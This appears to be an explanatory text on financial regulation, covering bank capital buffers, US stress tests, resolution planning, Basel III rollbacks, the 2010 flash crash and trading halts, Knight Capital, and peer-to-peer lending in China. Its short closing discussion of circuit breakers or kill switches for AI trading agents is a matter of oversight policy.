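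The best evidence on this idea comes from an older Spanish rule called dynamic provisioning. From 2000, Spanish banks had to set aside reserves in good years for losses that had not yet appeared on any particular loan. In *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) used detailed records of loans and loan applications to compare lending to the same company by banks that the rule affected more and banks that it affected less. A company that wanted to borrow less might have cut its borrowing from both kinds of bank equally, so a difference between them points to the banks rather than the company.

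When the crisis came, an extra percentage point of bank buffer raised credit to companies by about 9 percentage points, employment at those companies by about 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. In the boom, however, companies that got less credit from the affected banks mostly borrowed from others, so the rule did little to restrain borrowing overall. Spain still had a huge property boom, and the reserves were much too small for the losses that followed. In 2012 its government needed about €41 billion of European money to recapitalise failing banks.

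An authority also has to raise the buffer before it can release it, and lenders and politicians least want a higher buffer during a boom. The US countercyclical buffer was at zero when the pandemic arrived in 2020. The Basel Committee found some evidence that temporary cuts to capital requirements supported lending in the countries that made them.

### The 2009 stress test

The 19 largest American banking groups together held two-thirds of the assets in the country's banking system. At the end of 2008 all of them had more capital than the rules required, but investors did not believe it was enough. In late February 2009 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies began a stress test of all 19 at the same time, calculating whether each would survive a specified severe scenario (Federal Reserve, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, 2009).

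Supervisors gave the banks two economic scenarios for the next two years, one close to economists' average forecast and one with a deeper recession. They also suggested a range of loss rates for each type of loan, such as 21% to 28% for subprime mortgages in the deeper recession. Each bank estimated its own losses and could depart from the range if it had evidence to support doing so. Supervisors then checked the banks' estimates against their own benchmarks and made the final estimates themselves. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the test, according to *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009). By comparison, the SEC had used about twenty people to watch the five investment banks.

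In the worse scenario, the 19 groups would lose about $600 billion over two years. This included losses on 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. They could cover about $363 billion from earnings and existing reserves. Nine groups had enough capital to absorb their share of the remaining losses and stay above the test's targets. The other ten needed $185 billion more capital as of the end of 2008, almost all of it common equity. By May they had covered about $110 billion by selling assets, restructuring their capital and earning more than the test assumed, leaving about $75 billion to raise. The Federal Reserve gave them a month to produce a plan and six months to carry it out.

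The supervisors published the results for each bank, although they normally keep examinations secret. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) reports that nine of the ten groups then raised the money from private investors. The tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, received capital from the Treasury. Officials at the banks, rating agencies and regulators told the auditors that publication had strengthened confidence. They had an interest in saying so, and the effect of the test is difficult to isolate because the government was supporting the banks in several other ways that spring. The private investment is stronger evidence, because those investors risked their own money after seeing the figures.

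Critics at the time thought the worse scenario was too mild. First-year losses were generally below half of the two-year estimate, although GMAC's losses in several categories exceeded its full two-year estimates within twelve months. Treasury's promise of capital was probably as important as the accuracy of the numbers, because it gave banks with bad results a source of funding. According to GAO, some observers warned that publishing such results without a public backstop could start runs on the weakest banks.

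### When banks can predict the test

Congress made the tests annual in 2010, and since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used the results to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. A bank that would lose more in the test scenario has to hold a larger buffer, with a minimum of 2.5%. This method is more precise than a fixed buffer, but it gives banks a strong reason to work out how the test will treat each asset.

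*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared the published results from four rounds of stress tests. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Results also looked very similar across the scenarios used in 2014. This may be partly because a large bank's business doesn't change much in a year. But a test that ranks banks the same way under every scenario produces little new information, and a bank that knows which loans the test treats leniently can make more of them. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested using more varied scenarios.

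Banks have argued for more predictability. In 2024 their trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, claiming that it had to consult the public on models and scenarios before using them to set legally binding requirements. They had a point about fairness, because a bank could miss its capital requirement because of a model it had never seen and could not challenge.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised rules to make its annual stress test more transparent and the test's effect on capital less volatile. The vote was 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public will be able to comment each year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years, so a bank whose results implied a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next would have to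 hold 4%. The Federal Reserve expects year-to-year swings in requirements to fall by about half, without a material change in the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*).

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the new rules, said that they would significantly weaken the test and leave the system relying on an exercise without credibility. The rules do retain some variety, since banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. But averaging will slow the response when a bank's risks grow quickly, and publishing the scenarios for comment gives banks longer to prepare for them.

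### Planning for a bank's failure

Capital makes failure less likely, but a large bank can still fail. When Lehman collapsed, nobody had a plan for keeping its essential services running while its owners and creditors took the losses. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, adopted a standard for resolution. Resolution is the planned winding-down of a failing firm without public rescue or wider damage. The largest banks must now prepare resolution plans, or "living wills", that identify the services that must continue, the subsidiaries and suppliers that provide them, and the steps an authority could use to take control.

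The plans depend on debt that can take losses without causing a panic. From 2022 the rules required most of the largest international banks to have capital and suitable long-term debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets. Suppose the example bank had issued $30 of such bonds and then lost its entire $34 of capital. In a process called a bail-in, the authority could cancel the old shares over a weekend and convert the bonds into new shares. The bank would open on Monday with $30 of capital, the former bondholders would own it, and its depositors would still have all their money.

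Authorities have had few chances to test resolution on a very large bank. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) reports that authorities had resolved three systemically important banks in recent years, and that governments were still using public money for small and medium-sized ones. The largest international banks had, on average, more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 countries or territories. *Twelve years after the financial crisis* (2021), a response to a draft of the same evaluation, argues that important gaps remained in cross-border resolution, in funding a bank while authorities restructure it, and in valuing its assets quickly enough. It also questions whether resolution is politically feasible, because a government has to impose losses on investors at the height of a panic.

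The rescue of Credit Suisse in March 2023 gave some support to those doubts. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, one of the world's systemically important banks, but they instead arranged an emergency takeover by UBS, with public loans and a guarantee against some of the losses. The plan was still useful as a fallback in case the takeover fell through, but the authorities did not trust it enough to make it their first choice.

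### Whether the reforms worked

The Financial Stability Board could not observe the risk of a crisis directly, so it looked at how banks and investors behaved. If investors expect a government to rescue a big bank, they lend to it more cheaply than its risks justify. This funding advantage shrank after 2012, when the reforms began to take effect, but remained at least as large as before the crisis. The comparison is hard to interpret because investors before the crisis underestimated almost every bank's risk. Bonds that would take losses in a resolution gave clearer evidence. Investors demanded extra interest on them, and the extra was larger at riskier banks.

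It also used a model to estimate the costs and benefits. In the model, more capital makes crises rarer and less severe, but banks pass the whole cost on to borrowers, who then invest less. The estimated benefit was 0.30% of GDP and the estimated cost was 0.09%, or about $216 billion and $65 billion for the Board's member economies. Several assumptions bias the result against the reforms; for example, the model assumes that borrowers cannot go to a cheaper lender. But the benefit is calculated from the harm that extra capital should prevent, rather than observed.

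The Basel Committee used data collected from individual banks since 2011 to test whether the banks that had to change most under Basel III also improved most, which helps to separate the effect of the rules from the general recovery. The more affected banks raised their common equity ratios by more, largely by adding capital rather than by shrinking or moving into assets with lower risk weights. Their costs of debt and equity also fell further. Some evidence suggested that banks that started with weak ratios expanded their lending more slowly, but total bank lending grew in most countries.

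One weakness of that design is that the banks with the least capital were also the ones that investors were most worried about, so they would probably have rebuilt some of it without new rules. Both bodies were also evaluating reforms that they had helped to write. Most of their data stops in 2019, after a decade of low interest rates and no major banking crisis. Banks coped well during the pandemic, but governments and central banks were supporting their borrowers on an enormous scale. Large banks can absorb bigger losses than in 2007, and much of that improvement is due to the rules. It is less certain how much the rules reduced the risk to the whole system, partly because some of that risk moved elsewhere.

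### Risk moves outside the banks

The Financial Stability Board found that when the biggest banks cut back, other banks and financial firms lent instead, so the economy did not lose credit. However, some lending moved to firms without the same capital rules or supervisors. In the United States, for example, banks retreated from mortgages. Wiener (2026) argues in an *American Banker* opinion article, *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, that revised capital rules would improve the returns on mortgages enough to bring banks back.

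Regulators themselves moved some risk to clearing houses. After AIG's bailout, they required dealers to put standardised swaps through these firms, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. A single insurer can no longer use such contracts to cover everyone unnoticed. But banks' exposures to one another through these swaps have become exposures to a few clearing houses, whose failure would be extremely dangerous.

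In March 2020, a financial panic started outside the banks. As the pandemic spread, companies and investors rushed to withdraw cash from money market funds, which many of them used like bank accounts. Hedge funds that had bought US government bonds with borrowed money had to sell them, and so did foreign central banks and investment funds. Prices became erratic in the government bond market, which the rest of the financial system treats as safe. The Federal Reserve had to rescue markets, much as it had in 2008. It bought about $1 trillion of government bonds within a few weeks and also supported the money market funds.

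British pension funds ran into a similar problem in September 2022. Many had borrowed money to hold more government bonds, a strategy known as liability-driven investment. Suppose a fund holds £300 of bonds and borrowed £200 to buy them. If bond prices fall by 20%, the bonds are worth £240 and the fund's own share drops from £100 to £40. Its lenders ask for more collateral, and if it cannot find cash quickly, it has to sell bonds. Bond prices fell when the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, and many funds had to sell at the same time, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds and bought about £19 billion.

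Most of those pension schemes could meet their long-term obligations, and the rise in interest rates reduced the present value of the pensions they owed. They got into trouble because they could not raise cash within days. The Bank of England had looked at their use of borrowing in 2018, but its bank stress tests did not apply to them. Other regulators, some of them abroad, oversaw the schemes and the funds they invested in.

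In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that can extend the regulatory perimeter by placing a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the financial system. In 2013 and 2014 the council designated AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. GE Capital sold most of its business and lost the designation in 2016. MetLife sued, and a judge cancelled its designation in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what the extra regulation would cost the company. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and designated no other non-bank in the next seven years.

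GE Capital made itself less dangerous to escape designation, which suggests that designation can work. But to designate a firm, the council has to predict the damage that the firm's failure would cause and defend that prediction in court. In 2019 the council made designation harder by promising to try regulating risky activities first, a promise it withdrew in 2023. Designation would also have done little about March 2020, when the pressure came from many funds selling at once, none of them obviously essential on its own.

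### Delay and retreat

Basel III took many years to take effect. The Basel Committee announced the first reforms in 2010, and most member countries were applying the risk-based capital standard by the end of 2013. The leverage ratio became a binding international minimum in 2018, ten years after Lehman failed. The final package, agreed in December 2017, was due to take effect in January 2023. A long transition has some merit, because banks that have to raise capital quickly during a recession may stop lending. But banks can also use the time to lobby, and governments may change before the rules take effect.

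American regulators first proposed their version of the final package in July 2023. It would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%, and the banks campaigned hard against it. On 19 March 2026, under the next administration, regulators issued new proposals for implementing the same international agreement (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). These formally rescind the earlier ones (Holland & Knight, 2026). They would cut large banks' requirements by about 4.8%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, which reported in October that the Federal Reserve hoped to finish by the end of the year.

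Regulators have relaxed the leverage rule for the largest American banks. The change took effect on 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt it from January, according to Reg Report's *Banking agencies ease leverage capital requirements for largest banks* (2025). At group level, these banks previously had to hold capital 2 percentage points above the 3% minimum. The extra amount is now half of each bank's surcharge for systemic importance. American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* puts the reduction in required Tier 1 capital at less than 2% for the groups but 28% for some of their bank subsidiaries.

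A serious argument for this change is that a leverage ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, which can discourage banks from buying bonds. In March 2020, it would have helped if big banks had been readier to buy the bonds that others were selling. But the subsidiaries hold the insured deposits, so the figure for the whole group understates how much a cut there matters. The change also weakens the one capital requirement that does not depend on estimates of risk.

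According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, recent rules and proposals would together lower the Tier 1 capital that banks must hold by between 5.6% and 7.9% compared with the requirements in November 2025, with larger reductions for some types of bank than others. RegAlert's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) summarises an announcement in which regulators say that capital would stay well above its level before the crisis. That is probably right, and a cut of this size would leave most of the post-crisis increase in place.

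Some large banks are pressing for further reductions, including a smaller surcharge. But Asharq Al-Awsat reports that most of the executives it describes would prefer a quick vote on a package that Democrats on the Federal Reserve's board can also support. They expect a looser rule passed by one party to last only until the other party returns to power.

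## Trading halts and access controls after the 2010 flash crash

American stock exchanges introduced new trading halts five weeks after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The leverage ratio, by contrast, became binding ten years after Lehman failed. A halt is a much smaller intervention than a capital requirement. It lasts a few minutes, costs firms little, and does no lasting damage if it proves unnecessary.

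### The crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already worried about Europe, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or speed.

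Trading volume can be high even when few buyers want to hold the contracts. Suppose the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells 1,800 in the next. If other traders then pass contracts rapidly among themselves and volume rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though nobody new wants to hold them.

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the inquiry, describes how orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts on the morning of the crash to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., and to 1,000 within about four more minutes. The price fell 5% in five minutes.

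At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a new price. Buyers came back and the E-mini began to recover.

Shares kept trading during the pause, and some of the worst prices came after it. Trading firms told the SEC that they had pulled back because they had reached their own risk limits or could not tell whether the prices they saw were real. The only bids then left for some sell orders were "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy at a penny or so that firms never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose more than 25% in five minutes. The Dow Jones index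 fell by roughly 1,000 points during the day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the emphasis on a single seller. It calculated that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The joint report's own figures are consistent with this, since the fund had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. Berman replied that the order mattered because of how other traders reacted to it over several minutes. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures make it hard to believe that the order alone explains the crash.

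Many people blamed high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini account and found that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 that the fund was selling. So the market could run out of buyers even while its fastest traders behaved normally. Berman found that in the share market such firms became net sellers shortly before 2:45, as did the market as a whole. He rejected the claim that they had caused the crash, as well as the claim that they had steadied prices.

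In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the flash crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but it remains unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash.

Regulators could not see enough of the market to settle such questions quickly. The CFTC collected its data within weeks because E-minis trade on one exchange. Shares trade on many exchanges, each of which kept records in its own format, and an SEC team spent three months combining them.

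### The new rules

Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. It approved them in June, more than three months before the joint report on the crash appeared. The SEC could act before it had an explanation because a pause responds to a sudden price move whatever the cause.

| Measure | Adopted | Took effect | Time since the crash |
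|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses for single shares | June 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Market access rule | November 2010 | July and November 2011 | 14 to 19 months |
| Price bands for single shares | May 2012 | From April 2013 | Nearly 3 years |
| Lower thresholds for market-wide halts | May 2012 | April 2013 | Nearly 3 years |
| Single record of all orders | July 2012 | Brokers began reporting in June 2020 | 10 years |

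Under the original pilot, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Berman had identified a problem with firms' private pauses, which came at different times and left fewer buyers for everyone else. The common pause also addressed this by giving all firms time to check their data and return together.

Under the pilot, a single mistaken trade at a penny could trigger a pause, but only after it had gone through. Price bands prevent such trades. For most large companies' shares, the band runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $100 cannot trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes.

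Market-wide halts date from 1988, after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the flash crash stopped just short of it. The revised rule measures the S&P 500 against the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

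The market access rule adds an earlier check, at the broker. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the crash, because some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without checking the orders first. Brokers must now have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches an exchange if it looks like a mistake or a duplicate, or would take the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

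### Knight Capital

The market access rule was fully in force by 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened.

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. That week it installed new code, which reused a software switch that had once activated a function Knight abandoned in 2003. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, so the switch turned on the old function there. That function no longer tracked how much of an order it had completed, so it kept sending new orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, buying about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and selling about $3.15 billion of shares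 it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

A market-wide halt was no use here, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others and the overall index barely moved. A pre-trade control could have stopped the orders before they reached the market. Knight had a suitable limit, a $2 million maximum on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

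Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, but it had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without checking whether any were missing. The chief executive's certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that its controls complied. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

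Knight is a difficult case for supporters of market-led oversight. Most of the loss fell on Knight's own shareholders, so the firm had a strong incentive to prevent it, and having a second technician check the installation might have done so. But an official who only read Knight's paperwork would not have done much better. To find the gap in the firm's controls, an examiner would have had to ask what happened when the account went over $2 million, and preferably watch a test.

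### Later tests of the halts

On 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares fell steeply, American shares opened sharply lower and the price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. But many of the shares were halted or had not yet opened, so the firms could not value the baskets or hedge their risk, and they stopped bidding. Some funds fell more than 20%, far more than the shares they held, and several were halted repeatedly. Each halt was reasonable for the individual security, but together the halts removed information that traders needed to price other securities. The exchanges later changed their reopening auctions to let prices adjust further before trading resumed.

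The market-wide halts were first triggered under the new thresholds in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes and resumed without a breakdown. The index still closed 12% down on 16 March, because investors were reacting to a pandemic, which a 15-minute pause could not change.

Trading halts worked much worse in China. From 1 January 2016 its exchanges halted share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and closed for the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the halt. The same happened on 7 January, and the market closed for the day about half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

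### The magnet effect

Critics blamed China's failure on the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins and so trigger it. If the index is down 6% and a 7% fall would close the market until the next day, a fund manager who needs cash immediately may sell to avoid being trapped, even if she thinks shares are already too cheap. Other managers reason the same way, much like depositors in a bank run.

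On this reasoning, the design of the halt matters a great deal. In China, the thresholds for the first halt and for closing the market for the day were only two percentage points apart, and prices there often moved that much. In the United States, a trader who fails to sell before the 7% threshold has to wait 15 minutes, and the market closes for the day only if it falls another 13 percentage points.

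Most of the statistical evidence comes from daily price limits on single shares, which block trades beyond a certain price but do not halt trading. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) traces the theory of a magnet effect to Subrahmanyam (1994) and calls the evidence controversial. Some of the studies it reviews find the effect at both the upper and lower limits, while others find it mainly when prices are rising. One finds a cooling-off effect when prices are falling, meaning that trading calms near the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also reports calming.

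Market-wide halts are too rare for much statistical work. On both days that China halted trading, its index quickly went from a 5% loss to a 7% loss, but investors also had fresh reasons to sell, including a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares kept falling for much of January after the rule was removed, so the halts had not created the pessimism. A review by American exchanges and trading firms found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, in March 2020. But they were judging their own system, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without it. Traders probably hurry when a halt would lock them in for a long time, but the evidence that short halts have this effect is weak.

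Halts also seem to work better for some shocks than others. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulated a market of computer traders and found that halts and price limits had basically the same effect when they used the same price range and time period. Halts did better only when erroneous orders were pushing down the price of a single share. This result comes from a simulation, but it fits the record, since a pause gives people time to discover a mistake but can do much less when the bad news is true.

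### When an automatic trigger works better than judgement

In May 2010, an official would have had only a few minutes to decide whether to halt trading, without the data that the SEC later took three months to assemble. The official would also have had to answer to everyone who lost money because of the decision. A trigger agreed in advance avoids both problems and stops every exchange at the same moment. The drawback of this speed is that the trigger will sometimes halt trading when it shouldn't.

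That is acceptable when the signal is easy to measure, stopping does little harm and the halt is easy to reverse. Share trading meets all three conditions fairly well, at least for short halts. Everyone can see a 7% fall, most investors can wait 15 minutes, and an auction restarts the market. Knight's order system met them too. The firm could have counted the orders going out, and it would have lost some of a morning's business by switching the system off.

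Bank supervisors rarely face such easy conditions. Fast credit growth is measurable, but it may reflect a dangerous boom or a healthy recovery, so officials have to judge when to raise the countercyclical buffer. Stopping withdrawals at a bank is very disruptive and can start runs on other banks. A duty to shut down an AI model in an emergency would raise similar questions about what to measure and who depends on the service.

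### Circuit breakers for AI trading

On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the idea of similar safeguards for AI trading. Breeden (2026) notes in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but expects that this could change quickly. If many AI agents react the same way to an event, they could worsen a market fall. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the BIS to learn which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

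In the speech, Breeden raises these guardrails as a question for research. A news report on Euronext's site lists them among measures under consideration, which makes them sound closer to adoption than they are. Automatic controls are still worth taking seriously because, as Breeden points out, people are unlikely to be able to approve every action an agent takes.

Existing halts cover AI agents because they respond to prices regardless of who is trading. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be new, and harder to design. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, and someone would have to define a fault precisely enough for a computer to detect it within seconds. If agents were doing much of the buying, the switch could also make a fall worse by removing buyers from the market, as happened in May 2010 when trading firms withdrew. A control at each broker that could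 cut off one malfunctioning agent carries less of that risk, provided someone has tested that it works.

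## Online lending in China, the United Kingdom and the United States

Peer-to-peer lending platforms are websites that let people lend directly to other people or small businesses. Zopa opened the first one in Britain in 2005. Prosper followed in the United States in early 2006 and Ppdai in China in 2007. The three countries had much the same product at almost the same time but regulated it very differently, which makes them useful to compare.

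### How a platform turns into a bank

Suppose a saver lends £1,000 through a platform, which spreads it over 100 one-year loans of £10 at 8% interest. If four borrowers repay nothing, she loses £40 and earns about £77 in interest from the others. The platform charges fees for finding borrowers and collecting repayments, but the saver bears the losses. A platform like this can't suffer a run, because it owes savers only what the borrowers pay.

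That changes if the platform guarantees the savers' money. Suppose it has arranged £10 million of loans and keeps a reserve fund of £300,000 to cover defaults. If 2% of the loans fail, the fund covers the £200,000 loss. If 5% fail, the fund is £200,000 short, and savers who hear about it have a reason to withdraw their money before others do. Some platforms give no legal guarantee but advertise a "provision fund", which savers may treat as a guarantee.

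Pooling savers' money in one account makes the problem harder to see, because the platform can use new savers' money to repay old savers on time even when borrowers default. Short-term funding adds another danger. If a borrower needs the money for two years but savers want theirs back after three months, the platform has to find a replacement saver seven times. If it can't find new savers for one quarter, it runs out of cash even though the borrower is paying on time.

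A platform that does all this takes the risks of a bank without a bank's capital, liquid assets or deposit insurance. It also looks healthy as long as new money arrives, so there is no signal comparable to a 7% fall in share prices that could trigger an automatic halt.

### China's boom

Chinese platforms mostly just matched lenders with borrowers until about 2012. Then competition for savers grew fierce and guarantees spread. By 2016 almost every platform offered one, according to Gu, Gui and Huang (2021), three economists who explain the shift in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?*

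In the model, a regulator can watch only a fixed number of platforms. If it can watch 50, each platform has a 50% chance of being watched when there are 100 platforms and a 1% chance when there are 5,000. A platform that only matches savers with borrowers earns a modest fee. A platform that offers a guarantee takes in savers' money and can keep it if the regulator isn't watching. Once there are enough platforms, all of them do better by offering guarantees. This happens sooner if savers believe every guarantee, because they refuse to use a platform without one.

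In the model, every unmonitored platform with a guarantee steals the money, which overstates how common theft was. Owners absconded in 19% of 6,292 recorded failures, and authorities investigated another 6% for possible fraud. But fraud was much more common among the largest failures. Gu and colleagues list 30 that left more than 1 billion yuan unpaid, and 27 of these involved convictions for financial fraud.

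China had almost no regulation of platforms before 2015. Many had registered as consulting or technology companies with little capital, which kept them outside the regulatory perimeter. Officials also had some reason to leave them alone, because banks often turned away small businesses and platforms charged borrowers less than informal lenders did. One-year bank deposits paid 1.75%, while platforms promised double-digit returns, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's P2P 'financial refugees' face never ending wait*. Platform lending rose from $5.5 billion in 2013 to $201 billion in 2016, according to Huang (2022), a shorter paper with the same title as the joint one.

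The best-known fraud was Ezubao, which collapsed in December 2015. It offered returns of 9% to 14.6% a year on investment projects but was a Ponzi scheme. Police arrested 21 people on suspicion of defrauding about 900,000 investors of more than 50 billion yuan, or $7.6 billion (Toh, 2016, *Here Are Some of China's New Rules on P2P Lending*).

### Rules, then a campaign

In August 2016 China's banking regulator and other agencies issued detailed rules for online lending platforms. Platforms could no longer guarantee repayment, raise money for themselves or turn loans into securities, and they had to keep customers' money in separate accounts at commercial banks. The rules also limited how much one person or company could borrow. Further rules in 2017 required platforms to publish information that a third party had verified.

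These rules addressed the right dangers, but thousands of platforms were already breaking them, and local officials had far too few staff to check compliance. Outstanding loans kept growing for more than a year and peaked at 1.3 trillion yuan in late 2017, according to Caixin's *Is China's Once-Booming P2P Sector Facing a Dead End* (2019).

Alongside the rules, the government began what scholars of China call regulation by campaign. In such a campaign, central leaders set a goal, and agencies, local governments and the police pursue it together for a limited period, instead of supervising firms continuously. The campaign against platforms intensified in 2018, the year of the largest wave of failures, and affected even Lufax, one of the biggest platforms (BloombergQuint, *China's Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*).

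In November 2019 the campaign's central office told the remaining platforms to become small-loan companies. Most had less than a year to clear their existing loans, but some large ones could take up to two years (East & Partners, *China's P2P lending industry must close within two years*, 2019). Caixin counted more than 3,600 working platforms in November 2015 and 427 in October 2019. China Banking News reports that 29 remained in June 2020, three at the start of November and none by the middle of that month.

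Guo Shuqing, the head of China's banking regulator, said in August 2020 that platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan, about $115 billion (Chen, Leng and Woo, for Reuters). Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) reports that police had recovered a little over 80 billion yuan in assets by February 2021. Investors' final loss depends on how much of the 800 billion yuan was recovered after August 2020.

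The campaign probably caused some of that loss. A platform with guarantees and short-term funding needs new savers, and the threat of closure scares them away. Borrowers who expect a platform to disappear also have less reason to repay it. Nobody can say how much of the 800 billion yuan investors would have recovered under a slower closure. But many platforms were frauds, and a slower closure would have given them time to defraud more people.

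### Ant Group

The Chinese state moved much faster against Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba. Ant lent to consumers through its Alipay app, but it didn't take the money from small savers. By June 2020, the consumer and small-business loans arranged through its platform totaled about 2.15 trillion yuan, well above the peak for all the peer-to-peer platforms combined. Ant kept only about 2% of these loans on its own balance sheet. Banks and other financial institutions funded the rest, or investors bought them as securities.

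On an average loan of 10,000 yuan, Ant had about 200 yuan at stake. It earned fees for finding borrowers and judging whether they would repay, while others took nearly all of the loss if they did not. American mortgage lenders had a similar incentive before 2008. In Ant's favour, the banks held capital against their share, had their own supervisors and were responsible for the final decision to lend. But about 100 banks used Ant's platform, and the smaller ones had little ability to check its credit assessments. If Ant misjudged how borrowers would behave in a recession, its partners would all lose money at the same time.

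Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators and compared Chinese banks to pawnshops. Regulators summoned him and two Ant executives on 2 November and published draft rules for online lenders the same day. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong listing.

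The draft required an online lender to provide at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. In February 2021 the banking regulator issued a binding version for banks, which applied from 2022. If all 2.15 trillion yuan had been joint loans, the 30% minimum would have raised Ant's share from 43 billion yuan to 645 billion. But the rule did not cover loans that a bank funded entirely, so a company could avoid the requirement by lending nothing and only charging for introductions.

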